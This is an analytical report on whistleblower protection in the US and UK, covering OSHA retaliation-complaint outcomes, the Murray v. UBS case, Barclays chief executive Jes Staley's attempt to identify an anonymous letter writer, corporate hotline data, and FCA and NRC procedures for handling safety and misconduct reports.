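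Moberly's 3.6% is probably most fairly compared with the share of merit findings among the cases that OSHA either upheld or dismissed, which was 9 out of 475, or 1.9%. The rate for those six years was not unusually low. OSHA's *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received* lists eight merit findings in 375 Sarbanes-Oxley determinations for fiscal 2016 and 2017, or about 2%.

The 1.1% merit rate probably leaves out many of the strongest complaints, because a company that expects to lose has good reason to settle before OSHA issues a finding. If settlements count as successes, about 21% of the Sarbanes-Oxley determinations favored the employee.

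GAO found that whistleblowers who settled usually received some money, but OSHA's tables don't include the amounts, so it is hard to tell how good the settlements were. An employee who got two years' pay and one who got a few thousand dollars and a neutral reference would both count as settled. The low merit rate probably reduces these payments, because a company has less reason to offer a large sum when OSHA rarely finds against employers.

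The settlement figures may also be too high. OSHA's data for fiscal 2007 show that whistleblowers got a favourable outcome in 21% of complaints across all statutes, nearly always through a settlement. GAO checked the files and found that some complaints recorded as settled had been dismissed or withdrawn, and it put the true figure at about 19%. The equivalent figure for 2018 to 2023 is 25%, which could be a modest improvement if OSHA's records are now accurate.

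Kick-outs, the cases that complainants move to federal court, add further uncertainty. Sarbanes-Oxley accounted for more than a quarter of all OSHA's kick-outs but only 4% of its determinations. People who can find a lawyer willing to take a case to federal court may have better claims than average, and OSHA's figures do not include any wins there.

OSHA's tables also leave out the reasons for dismissals, so they don't show whether employees still lose mainly because they missed filing deadlines or weren't covered by the Act.

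### Do engineers fare better than accountants?

The aviation and nuclear figures are useful here because reports under those statutes often concern safety problems. The legal tests are also very similar, and Congress copied the Sarbanes-Oxley procedure from AIR21, so any large differences in outcomes should come mostly from the complainants, their employers and how OSHA handles their cases.

The differences between the three statutes are fairly small. Merit findings and settlements together made up 21% of determinations under Sarbanes-Oxley, 19% under AIR21, the aviation statute, and 28% under the nuclear statute. Aviation employees won merit findings more than twice as often as Sarbanes-Oxley complainants, but they settled less often. There were only two merit findings under the nuclear statute, so one more would have raised the merit rate by half.

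Some of the remaining gap comes from the rules on going to court. AIR21 has no kick-out provision, which would let employees move a complaint to court, so every aviation complaint stays with the Labor Department. Nuclear employees can move theirs, but only after a year. Excluding kick-outs raises the Sarbanes-Oxley success rate to 23%, a little further above the aviation rate.

The bigger problem is that OSHA only sees people who file complaints. A mechanic whose airline fixed the problem she reported without retaliating never files, and neither does one who settled privately before contacting OSHA. Aviation and nuclear power also have their own reporting systems, which could change how often employers retaliate and which cases reach OSHA. A 28% success rate for nuclear complaints might mean that nuclear employers settle more quickly, or that nuclear employees only complain when they have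 a strong case.

These figures can't show which industry treats whistleblowers best, but they suggest that OSHA is not much harder on people who report engineering problems than on people who report fraud, at least when a statute clearly covers them.

Complaints under all three statutes have become less common. According to OSHA's longer series, the agency accepted 235 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints for investigation in fiscal 2008 and 106 in fiscal 2023. Nuclear complaints fell from 64 in fiscal 2013 to 13 in fiscal 2023. Employers may be retaliating less, or employees may have lost faith in the process or found better options. The numbers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

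Little information is available for years after fiscal 2023, the latest year listed on OSHA's statistics page in May 2026. According to Conn Maciel Carey, OSHA accepted 3,352 complaints under all statutes in 2025, up from an average of 3,027 a year between 2018 and 2023.

### Fourteen years of Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray, the UBS strategist who said that traders had pressed him to slant his research, had a strong retaliation claim that went from OSHA to court. He complained to his supervisor in December 2011 and again in January 2012. UBS fired him about a month after the second complaint, and he first sued later that year.

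The jury found for him in December 2017 but awarded less than a third of the $3 million or more he had asked for, according to American Banker's *UBS ordered to pay $903,000 for firing mortgage market analyst*. Judge Katherine Polk Failla immediately urged both sides to settle, warning that appeals could cause long delays and perhaps a second trial, both of which happened.

The first appeal was about motive, and the Supreme Court rejected the "retaliatory intent" requirement that the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court covering New York, had imposed. The justices treated retaliatory intent as something like hostility. A manager can treat an employee worse because of her report without being hostile to her. For example, he might like an employee who has reported a fraud, but move her to a worse job because her colleagues no longer want to work with her.

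UBS had argued that without this requirement, employers would be liable for innocent personnel decisions. According to Justia's summary, the Court answered that the employer's defence already protects a company that would have fired the employee anyway.

The ruling helped whistleblowers, but it did not change the law everywhere, because the Fifth and Ninth Circuits had already rejected an intent requirement. Holland & Knight's *No Retaliatory Intent Required?* (2024) told employers that the decision was nothing new. That is a little too dismissive, since employees in New York would otherwise have had to prove retaliatory intent, which is hard when managers are careful about what they write down.

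In the second appeal, *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit majority found two faults with the phrase "tended to affect in any way", which the trial judge had used to explain "contributing factor" to the jury. Jurors might have thought it was enough that whistleblowing tends to get people fired in general, even if it had not affected Murray. They might also have counted an effect that did not make the firing more likely. For example, a company might consult a lawyer before firing a whistleblower because of her report, even if the report had no effect on whether it fired her.

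Judge Myrna Pérez dissented. She thought no reasonable juror would have understood the instruction in either way, and she pointed to a note sent during deliberations in which the jurors asked whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision or also people who had influenced it, including someone who simply chose not to fight for Murray.

The note is good evidence for the dissent because it suggests the jurors were thinking hard about the right question, which was who at UBS had caused Murray to lose his job. The majority's best reply was that the trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had seen, so even a small error could have changed the result.

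Because of the ruling, a whistleblower in New York, where many large financial firms are based, may for now face a slightly stricter test in court than whistleblowers elsewhere. Murray cited decisions from ten other federal appeals courts that had used the phrase the court rejected, although the majority noted that none of them had considered whether it was suitable for a jury.

After the Supreme Court refused to hear the case again, Judge Failla ordered a full retrial on February 19, 2026. She dismissed the case three weeks later after the two sides settled, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*. Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026) called it a 14-year-old lawsuit.

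Few employees could keep a case going for that long. In 2020 Murray won legal costs of nearly twice his damages, though only about half of what his lawyers had requested, and he later lost that award. A clerk who earns $50,000 a year and finds a new job after 12 months has lost perhaps $50,000 in pay. No lawyer could sensibly take her case for a share of that. She would need a quick result from OSHA, or a lawyer willing to risk going unpaid for the chance of winning and recovering the costs from the company.

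### OSHA's shrinking staff

OSHA has become less likely to resolve complaints quickly because it has had more of them and fewer staff to handle them. It had 100 whistleblower investigators in 2014 and 76 at the end of 2018, according to Ogletree Deakins. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General found that complaints had risen sharply while the programme's staff had shrunk. The auditors warned that investigations, already late before the pandemic, could take even longer.

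The decline has continued since then. Conn Maciel Carey reports that the programme had 145 full-time employees in 2023 and 114 in 2025. With the number of complaints slightly higher, each employee had nearly a third more new complaints to handle.

When GAO surveyed OSHA's whistleblower investigators for its 2009 report, nearly half said their equipment did not meet the needs of their jobs, and many wanted more training and legal help with the complex statutes they had to apply. OSHA is mainly a workplace safety agency, and some commentators had doubted from the start that it could judge complaints about securities fraud. OSHA replied that it already ran 13 other whistleblower programmes, all of which involved the same basic task of protecting people from retaliation. This is a fair point, since the investigator has to decide why a company fired an employee, not whether its accounts were false.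 But the investigator must also judge whether the employee reasonably believed they were false, which is harder without some knowledge of accounting, just as judging an engineer's warning about a valve is harder without some knowledge of engineering.

In 2026 the Trump administration proposed moving enforcement of most of these statutes out of OSHA. Under its budget for fiscal 2027, OSHA would keep retaliation complaints under the general workplace safety law, which make up about 70% of the total. A new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department would enforce the other 24 statutes, including Sarbanes-Oxley, and take 38 of the 114 employees who work on whistleblower complaints. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns*, the administration argued that this would help OSHA respond better to complaints about workplace safety.

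The new office would get a third of the employees and about 30% of the complaints, but a complaint about securities fraud or a nuclear reactor may well take longer to investigate than a typical workplace safety complaint. Its staff would also have to divide their time between retaliation complaints and enforcing both civil rights laws within the department and its programmes and rules protecting veterans and disabled people who work for federal contractors. However, a smaller team that no longer handled workplace safety complaints might become more expert in the remaining statutes.

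The plan would also move the aviation and nuclear statutes, so it would affect many of the engineers whom federal law protects. Some of their complaints fall under both the workplace safety law and another statute, and Conn Maciel Carey notes that it is unclear how the two offices would share such a case. The plan depends on Congress, which resisted similar cuts to the Labor Department the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Doubles Down on Labor Department Budget Cuts for 2027* (2026).

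## Barclays and the record of hotlines inside financial firms

Retaliation claims are so slow and uncertain that many employees would do better to report anonymously and never need to file one. But anonymity only protects them if the employer doesn't try to find out who they are. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, twice told the bank's security staff to identify the author of an anonymous letter about an executive he had helped recruit. At the time, Barclays had a whistleblowing team and a written policy protecting people who reported anonymously.

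### Two letters about a senior hire

The most detailed account of the case is the *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

On 21 June 2016 a Barclays board member received a letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. The writer raised personal concerns about the new executive and criticised how Staley had handled them at a previous employer. The letter reached the compliance department that day, and the whistleblowing team opened a case.

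Staley had a copy by 23 June. He thought the letter was malicious, although he believed some of the older allegations were true. He emailed it to a friend outside the bank and discussed it with another, hoping they would support the executive if the letter became public.

On 24 June the bank's New York office received a second letter with similar concerns, apparently from a group of employees. They signed it "Concerned FIGers", after the Financial Institutions Group, the division the executive had joined (Hamblin, 2019, *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*).

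Barclays' policy protected only employees. Staley recognised that it might cover the staff letter, so he did not pursue it. He assumed that the shareholder letter came from outside the bank, and on 28 June he asked the security department to identify its author. The next day senior colleagues, including the heads of compliance and legal, advised him not to, and he agreed to stop.

On 8 July the compliance department told Staley that the allegations about the hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated, and that it would not try to identify the author in this case. The PRA accepted that Staley misunderstood this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. But according to Hamblin's summary of the New York regulator's findings, the head of the whistleblowing team told Staley that the letters were still a whistleblowing matter and urged him not to look for the authors, though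 nobody in compliance wrote the warning down.

Three days later Staley told the security department that he had clearance to resume the search. He did not tell compliance, the lawyers or the rest of the board. Security sent the original envelope to a colleague in the United States, whose contacts found out when and where the sender had bought the postage, and what it cost. Hamblin reports that a US postal inspector provided this help after the bank misleadingly said that the letter involved "potential criminal activity". The security department then tried to get video of the purchase but could not, and on 3 August it told Staley that it had failed to identify the author.

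The whistleblowing team had largely finished its investigation by mid-September and found the allegations unsubstantiated. The board learned of Staley's search only in early 2017, and Barclays notified the UK regulators that March.

### How the letters gave clues to their authors

Before anyone looked at the envelope, Staley believed the shareholder letter came from someone who had worked with him and the executive at his former employer, because the writer knew about events there. The staff letter revealed even more about its writers, because they named their own division. They presumably did this to show that they knew what they were talking about, but it also ruled out nearly everyone else at the bank.

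The two letters arrived three days apart with similar allegations, and Staley thought the same people had probably sent both. The PRA pointed out that a search for whoever wrote one could therefore have exposed whoever wrote the other. If Staley had also suspected that the writers were employees, he could have looked for people in the Financial Institutions Group who had once worked at his former employer, which might have been a very short list. If the writers did work for Barclays, his mistaken confidence that they were outsiders may have protected them.

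The letter's delivery nearly exposed its author, regardless of its contents. A careful writer might remove every revealing detail and still not think about the camera at the post office.

Barclays' policy was also hard to apply to anonymous letters. It protected employees, but nobody can tell whether an anonymous writer is an employee without identifying them, so the whistleblowing team sensibly treated reports the same way whether they seemed to come from inside or outside the bank.

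The policy allowed the bank to identify an anonymous whistleblower only if the team found that the allegations were both false and malicious. Staley, a subject of the complaint, in effect made that judgement himself. According to Hamblin, the head of the whistleblowing team had told the chief information security officer not to continue without express approval from compliance. A phone call to compliance would have shown that Staley did not have that approval. Requiring security staff to get it directly from compliance, in writing, would be a simple way to prevent this.

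### Were the penalties large enough to deter?

On 11 May 2018 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave, fined Staley a total of £642,430. Each regulator started from 10% of his annual pay of about £4.6 million and took off 30% because he settled early. According to the FCA, this was the first case the two regulators had brought under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes senior people at financial firms personally accountable. Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus.

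The UK regulators did not fine Barclays. Beyoud (2018) reported in *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* that the New York Department of Financial Services fined the bank $15 million on 18 December 2018. According to American Banker, the department did not fine Staley personally.

The UK fines came to 14% of Staley's annual pay of £4.6 million, and the lost bonus brought the total to about a quarter. This was a real punishment, but one he could easily afford. Losing his job would have cost him far more. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Regulators Fine Barclays’ CEO for Errors of Judgement* (2018) noted that the regulators chose not to impose harsher sanctions, which could have included removing him.

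The regulators had some reasons for leniency. They found that Staley had failed to act with due care, not that he had lacked integrity. He made no money from the search, and he stopped the first time his colleagues told him to. The PRA put his conduct at the lower end of the scale and decided against increasing the fine for deterrence. It also thought that identifying the authors would have seriously damaged the bank's whistleblowing culture. But he failed to identify them because his staff could not get the video, not because he changed his mind.

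How well a penalty deters also depends on the chance of getting caught. If a chief executive thought that chance was one in five, a penalty of a quarter of a year's pay would have an expected cost of only 5% of a year's pay. For this reason, a less publicised part of the settlement may have been more useful than the fines. Until the end of 2020, Barclays had to tell the UK regulators each year about any attempt it had made to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Requiring every bank to do this permanently would probably deter more searches than a larger fine for the few executives who get caught.

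The New York regulator also found that Barclays had exempted its most senior managers and board members, the people best placed to order a search, from annual whistleblowing training that was supposed to cover everyone. The regulator later issued guidance for all the institutions it regulates. Mayer Brown's *Consumer Finance Monthly Breakfast Briefing* (2019) lists ten elements of an effective programme, including protections for anonymity and procedures for managing conflicts of interest. Either of these, properly enforced, would have kept Staley away from the letter.

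### The rules that require internal channels

In the United States, section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires every listed company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to submit such concerns confidentially and anonymously.

Most companies have complied, at least on paper. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* counted 244 companies that had reported, since 2008, a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline as a material weakness in their controls. Because companies identify these weaknesses themselves, the count probably misses hotlines that exist but nobody trusts.

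The UK rules are broader. Since March 2016, banks and other large financial firms have had to appoint a "whistleblowers' champion", a senior person who oversees the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the firm's whistleblowing procedures. The remaining rules took effect that September, about a month after Staley's search ended. They require an independent internal channel, training for all staff, and contracts that do not stop employees from making protected disclosures. Anyone can use the channel, not just employees, which removes the distinction Staley relied on.

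They also cover more subjects than section 301. Besides legal breaches, a person can report a failure to follow the firm's own policies, or behaviour likely to harm its reputation or finances. A bank engineer who believed managers were ignoring a serious flaw in the payment system could therefore use the channel even if nobody had broken the law. Section 301 would require the company to provide a channel for her concern only if it involved accounting or auditing.

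A champion can't protect whistleblowers if the firm's own procedures work against them. On 5 July 2016 Staley received the champion's monthly report on significant cases, which briefly described the cases about the two letters, even though he was the subject of the complaint.

### Do more reports lead to fewer lawsuits?

Stubben and Welch's study, which linked more internal reports to fewer lawsuits and smaller fines, is the best evidence on whether internal channels help companies. Stubben and Welch used NAVEX's data from 2004 to 2017 to measure how actively each firm used its reporting system, based on the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often managers reviewed them. They then compared these measures with what happened to the firm later, controlling for other differences between firms. NAVEX did not let them read what reporters had written, so they could not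 judge how serious or accurate the reports were.

The links were stronger over three years than over one. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, heavier use was associated with a 3.9% reduction in pending lawsuits over one year and 6.9% over three. For settlements, the reduction was 8.9% over one year and 20.4% over three. If a firm would otherwise have paid $10 million in settlements over three years, the saving would be about $2 million.

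Stubben and Welch found that firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits. The severity of firms' problems cannot explain this correlation, because firms with worse problems should have had more of both.

Good management could still explain much of the link. Firms that used their systems more were also older and more profitable, and their accounts showed fewer signs of managers adjusting earnings. The researchers' controls reduce this problem but can't remove differences that nobody measured. A study of companies that suddenly had to promote their hotlines for reasons unrelated to their conduct would be much more convincing.

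Stubben and Welch also found that employees rarely use these channels for the purpose Congress had in mind. Only 0.7% of the reports concerned accounting or finance, while 54.9% concerned human resources. The share about accounting fell after the Dodd-Frank Act introduced awards for external whistleblowers in 2010. Some employees may have taken their accounting concerns to the SEC instead, but the share would also have fallen if complaints about harassment and discrimination had grown faster than those about accounting.

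If employees did switch to the SEC, the companies lost a chance to fix problems early. But Stubben and Welch found no sign that firms with more internal reports also had more external ones, which should reassure managers who worry that a hotline encourages people to go to regulators.

### The latest hotline figures

NAVEX's benchmark for 2025 is much larger than the academic study, but NAVEX sells hotline software and presents high use of hotlines as a sign of trust. Its data leave out organisations that use other vendors or have no hotline. The benchmark covers every industry, with finance and insurance the third largest, so it is only a rough guide to financial firms.

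The median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees was a record, up from 1.57 in each of the two previous years. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous, a share that has barely changed since 2022. Another vendor, Safecall (2026), found that 56% of all its cases were anonymous.

Combining NAVEX's figures for each type of report suggests that only about 28% of all reports were anonymous, which is lower than the median. This is probably because some organisations log huge numbers of conversations and emails, in which people nearly always give their names. These channels accounted for 41% of all reports but only 23% at the median organisation. The 55% figure is more relevant to a company that mainly uses a hotline and web form.

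The type of report makes a large difference to both anonymity and outcomes:

| Type of report, 2025 | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 2.28% | 29% | 46% |
| Bribery and corruption | 0.45% | 41% | 40% |
| Workplace civility | 7.90% | 43% | 48% |
| Retaliation | 1.20% | 31% | 16% |
| Data privacy and protection | 5.30% | 8% | 74% |
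| Health and safety | 6.60% | 30% | 64% |
| Product quality and safety | 0.69% | 18% | 69% |

Reports about product safety are rare, but investigators confirm most of them, and more than 80% of the people who make them give their names. This is encouraging for engineers, but many of these reports probably concern things an investigator can check, such as a product that fails an industry standard. An engineer who thinks the standard test is too weak, like the one worried about the valve, would have a much harder case to prove.

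Investigators substantiated 46% of accounting reports, down from 61% in 2024, although the 2024 figure was unusually high. The median delay between an incident and an accounting report was 15 days, compared with eight for all reports, perhaps because employees need time to work out whether a strange entry is a mistake or fraud.

Retaliation reports made up 1.2% of the 2.37 million reports, or about 28,000, and had the lowest substantiation rate of all 24 types. Retaliation is harder to confirm than a missing laptop because the investigator has to work out why a manager acted. The investigator also usually works for the same employer as the manager, and may be reluctant to reach a finding that could help the employee in court. NAVEX's figures don't show how much each of these contributes to the low rate. Either way, an employee who reports retaliation through the company's own hotline can't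 count on the company to confirm it.

Organisations usually acted when investigators substantiated a report of any kind. They took no action in 13.7% of these cases, the lowest share in five years. The share was 36% at organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees.

### What happens to reports sent to the FCA

People in the UK can also report concerns about financial firms directly to the FCA. It reviewed 1,375 whistleblowing reports in the year to March 2026, according to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). That is far fewer than the SEC's 27,000 tips, but the FCA sends information from consumers and firms to other teams, so its count is probably closer to the number of insiders who come forward.

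The FCA received 22% more reports than the year before, but the number of times whistleblowers' information led to direct action fell from 908 to 523. (The earlier figures come from Finance Magnates' *FCA Reports 209 Consumer Duty Allegations Among 2,684 Whistleblowing Claims*.) A drop in the number of cases the FCA closed may partly explain the decline. It closed 468 in the first three months of 2025 and 265 in the same months of 2026.

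The quarterly data better show what happens to a typical report. The FCA closed 350 reports between April and June 2025. Eight led to "significant action", such as enforcement, limits on what a firm can do or a formal review by an outside expert. Another 147, or 42%, led to milder steps such as a visit or a request for information, according to Finance Magnates' *Whistleblowers Flag 98 Consumer Duty Issues at FCA in Q2*. The FCA recorded that 181, or 52%, informed its work but did not lead to direct action.

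A report in that last category that proves little by itself may become valuable when two more arrive about the same firm. But the category could also include good warnings that nobody followed up, and outsiders have no way to tell whether it does.

Significant action has since become more common. It followed 3% of the reports closed in the last quarter of 2025 and 9% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the FCA's *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q1*. Finance Magnates' *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold* lists 56 such cases in the second quarter, seven times as many as a year earlier, but puts the share of closed reports that led to any action at 43%, almost the same as before. The FCA seems to be acting more forcefully on about the same proportion of reports.

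Priya Dave, a former FCA lawyer now at the law firm Corker Binning, called a drop in reports in late 2025 "unsurprising" when so few led to significant action, as MoneyAge's *FCA receives 281 whistleblowing reports in Q4 2025* reported. Whistleblowers do take a large personal risk for an uncertain result, but the quarterly numbers don't fit her explanation well. The share of reports leading to significant action was even lower in the second quarter of 2025, at about 2%, and the number of reports then rose from 315 to 405. Most people deciding whether to report a problem at work have also probably never seen these statistics.

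People also seem more willing to give their names to the FCA than to a company hotline. In the first quarter of 2025, 100 of the 281 reports the FCA received (36%) were anonymous, well below the usual share for company hotlines and web forms in NAVEX's data. People may trust the regulator more than their employer, or those who are most afraid may not contact the FCA at all.

The FCA does not match outcomes to the subjects of the reports, so its figures can't show whether a warning about an unreliable trading system is more or less likely to lead to action than a complaint about mis-selling.

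## The US nuclear regulator's channels for safety concerns

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, and it employs engineers who can judge technical warnings. Plant workers and members of the public can report safety concerns through the NRC's allegation programme. NRC staff have a separate procedure for disputing the agency's technical decisions.

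If the engineer who doubts the valve test works at a nuclear plant, she can report her concern to the NRC without showing that anyone broke a rule. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the directive that governs the programme, defines an allegation as a claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in activities the NRC regulates, and it sets no threshold for accepting one. A safety test at the wrong temperature would be an inadequacy.

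### From the first call to the reply

An engineer can report a safety concern to any employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in person or by phone, email or letter. That employee cannot agree to hear anything off the record and should pass the report to an allegation coordinator within five days.

The NRC accepts anonymous reports but tries to persuade people to give their names. If a caller will not give her name, the employee writes down her number from caller ID, tells her so, and asks whether the NRC may call it if public safety requires. Telling her is honest, but recording the number could frighten a nervous caller, and staff must report any sign that the practice is harming the programme. An anonymous caller can also agree a code word with the NRC so that she can prove she is the same person when she calls back.

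The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, explains in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* why the agency prefers people to give their names when they raise concerns. The NRC wants to confirm that it has understood the concern before it sends inspectors, and it may have more questions later.

The NRC limits who learns the name of a person who reports a safety concern. Staff file the case under a number, and the inspectors who look into it do not normally know who reported it. Inspection reports address the problem without mentioning that anyone complained. If the operator asks whether a particular person is the source, the NRC will neither confirm nor deny it.

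The NRC has to tell her about the many exceptions. It may disclose her name to deal with an urgent safety problem, obey a court order, inform Congress or another agency, support an enforcement hearing or investigate deliberate wrongdoing. If she alleges retaliation, it always tells the employer who she is, because it could not investigate otherwise. If she finds these terms too weak, she can ask for a written confidentiality agreement, but this also has exceptions and is not available for retaliation complaints.

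An allegation review board meets within about 30 days to decide how much the concern matters for safety and who should check it. The board consists of a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other person from the responsible office. According to the NRC, its members generally do not use the whistleblower's name. They can order an inspection or a technical review, ask for help from specialists elsewhere in the agency, or question the plant's operator. If a technical concern is still open after six months, the board should meet again then and about every four months afterward.

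The engineer should get a letter within 30 days that restates her concerns, so she can correct any misunderstanding. When the NRC closes the case, it sends a second letter explaining what its staff did and concluded. If her facts were right but the staff saw no safety problem, they must acknowledge the facts in the letter and explain why they disagree with her. That is much more useful to her than being told her report was "unsubstantiated". Anonymous whistleblowers get no letters because the NRC has nowhere to send them.

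The watchdog group POGO told the NRC that NRC staff had sometimes used a person's earlier unproven allegation to discredit a new one. POGO said staff had also told some people that the agency had already looked into a matter when the new information went beyond the earlier case. This seems especially dangerous with technical reports, because two warnings about the same valve can concern different ways for it to fail.

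### Asking the operator

The NRC's policy is to ask the operator for information whenever possible and appropriate. The operator has the test records, the equipment and the people who ran the tests, and it can fix a fault before the NRC could order a repair.

The NRC's question to the operator may still reveal who raised the concern. The NRC leaves out the whistleblower's name and anything else that could identify her, but it has to give enough detail for the operator to investigate. If only four people worked on a valve test, a question about its temperatures suggests that one of them raised the concern. A broader question about valve testing would protect her better, but the operator could answer it with a general assurance.

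The NRC generally does not question the operator about a concern if it cannot describe the concern without exposing the whistleblower, unless the whistleblower accepts that risk. It also generally does not ask if the question could help someone undermine an investigation, or if the complaint is about the senior managers who would receive the question. An urgent safety problem can override all these limits.

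When the NRC does ask, it expects the operator to use qualified, independent reviewers and to justify how many people they interviewed and how many components they checked. NRC staff should then verify some of the answer, for example by inspecting the plant or asking further questions. They can also meet this requirement by confirming that the calculations the operator cites exist and are relevant. That would catch a careless or dishonest reply, but an NRC engineer would have to work through the valve test herself to establish whether it used the right temperatures.

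### The figures for 2024

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. The annual total has ranged from about 170 to 270 since 2020. Operators reported 48% of the concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking, often after investigating their own staff, so not all allegations came from whistleblowers.

Few people report anonymously. At the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, employees made eight of the site's 11 reports, contractors made two, and one was anonymous. At Saint Lucie in Florida, 75% of reports came from employees, 21% from contractors and 4% from anonymous sources. These anonymous shares are far below the norm for company hotlines. As with the FCA, this may be because people trust the regulator or because the most frightened never call. The NRC's staff may also be good at persuading callers to give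 their names.

The NRC substantiated 18% of concerns about reactors, at the bottom of the five-year range of 18% to 26%. For other users of nuclear material, such as fuel factories and hospitals, the figure was 39%. Both are well below the rate for product safety reports in NAVEX's data. This does not mean nuclear workers' reports are less accurate, because a factually correct concern still counts as unsubstantiated if the NRC decides the facts do not amount to a safety problem or a violation. Plants also presumably fix many obvious problems before anyone contacts the NRC.

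Retaliation, which the NRC calls discrimination, was the largest single category of concern. The outcomes so far are discouraging:

- **Basic claim:** 41% of the retaliation concerns at reactors included the basic elements of a claim.
- **Findings:** By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any retaliation concern raised in 2024, though most of those that merited investigation were still open.
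- **Withdrawals:** The NRC had closed 26% of the concerns with a basic claim. In 83% of those, the whistleblower had withdrawn.
- **Mediation:** The NRC offered mediation in 18 cases, and both sides accepted in eight. By April 2025 one had settled and two were still open, so the other five had apparently failed. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled.

A finding by the regulator in an employee's favour would not get her job back. To seek reinstatement, she has to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and mediation does not extend that deadline. The department rarely finds that complaints have merit.

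The NRC also uses the number of reports it receives from each plant's workers as a warning sign. Frequent internal reports can be a good sign, but a worker who contacts the NRC may have been afraid to speak up inside the company. The median plant had three reports to the NRC in 2024. Saint Lucie had 20, up from four the year before.

NRC inspectors at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance and two other departments, who said they felt free to raise concerns. But a separate team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their bosses.

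Counting reports would miss a plant where everyone is too scared to call the NRC, though the interviews in routine inspections should help. In the NRC's latest figures for Saint Lucie, reports from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025. The drop is hard to interpret because managers may have changed their behaviour or workers may have given up on reporting.

### Chilling effect letters

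When the NRC concludes that workers at a plant are afraid to raise safety concerns, it can send the operator a "chilling effect letter" asking it to fix the problem. The NRC does not have to prove that the operator retaliated against anyone.

In March 2016 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent a letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, about the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. In the letter, *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), the agency concluded from allegations, inspections and interviews that operators feared retaliation if they raised concerns. It was also worried that people outside the control room were improperly influencing the licensed operators who ran the reactor. It had not found any serious safety violation.

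The NRC gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan, which had to include an assessment by people independent of the operations department and a check for similar problems elsewhere. The NRC published the letter and asked TVA to tell the workforce about it promptly.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) acknowledged the problem within the 30 days. After the letter, it found that it had not effectively carried out all the promises it had made under a 2009 order to improve the climate for raising concerns, according to TVA's Office of the Inspector General. Nearly 13 months after the letter, the inspector general reported that Watts Bar still lacked a proper safety culture (Lochbaum, 2017, *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*). The NRC and TVA then agreed on a new order, with no fine, covering all three of TVA's nuclear plants and its corporate offices.

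The NRC had even less success when it tried to punish TVA for retaliating against particular people. In August 2020 it proposed a fine of $606,942 over the treatment of two former employees who had raised concerns about a chilled work environment, according to the NRC (2020). Nuclear News' *TVA fined over employee protection violations* (2020) reported that TVA denied all four violations. An NRC adjudicatory board then ruled that filing an internal complaint about a hostile work environment is not an adverse action against an employee. The agency withdrew all the violations and the fine in November 2021, according to Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021).

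The letter at least led to a quick admission and a plan, while the retaliation case took more than a year and ended with nothing. But the NRC does not always send a letter when it finds a climate of fear. It sent none in 2024 despite its findings at Saint Lucie, where it relied on follow-up inspections instead. An inspection in March 2025 found no new problems there.

### Dissent inside the NRC

An NRC employee who objects to a document that colleagues are still reviewing can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has taken a position, the employee can file a differing professional opinion, a written dissent that managers have to answer.

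The directive on these opinions, NRC (2023), requires an impartial panel of employees who know the subject to review the dissent. The dissenter has a say in setting up the panel, which can get help from outside the agency on highly specialised questions. The panel reports to a senior manager, usually the head of the office responsible, who decides and must give the dissenter reasons. The dissenter can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. A manager can also act as the dissenter's surrogate, which presumably lets the dissenter stay in the background.

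One published dissent concerned the Cooper plant in Nebraska. NRC inspectors visited in June 2017 and reported five violations that August. An NRC employee filed a differing professional opinion, arguing that the agency had penalised the plant for things that broke no federal requirement. A three-person panel agreed, concluding that the NRC's actions were unjustified, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*.

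In that case the dissenter thought the NRC had been too strict. A different panel upheld an employee's complaint that the agency had improperly dismissed safety concerns about another plant, the Columbia Generating Station. This is fairly good evidence that a panel of NRC employees can find against the NRC, though two cases chosen by a critic don't show how often it happens.

Managers can also hear a dissent and go ahead anyway. NRC staff noted in a paper to the commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence on their proposal to change how inspectors decide whether a problem is more than minor. The commissioners approved the change in March 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

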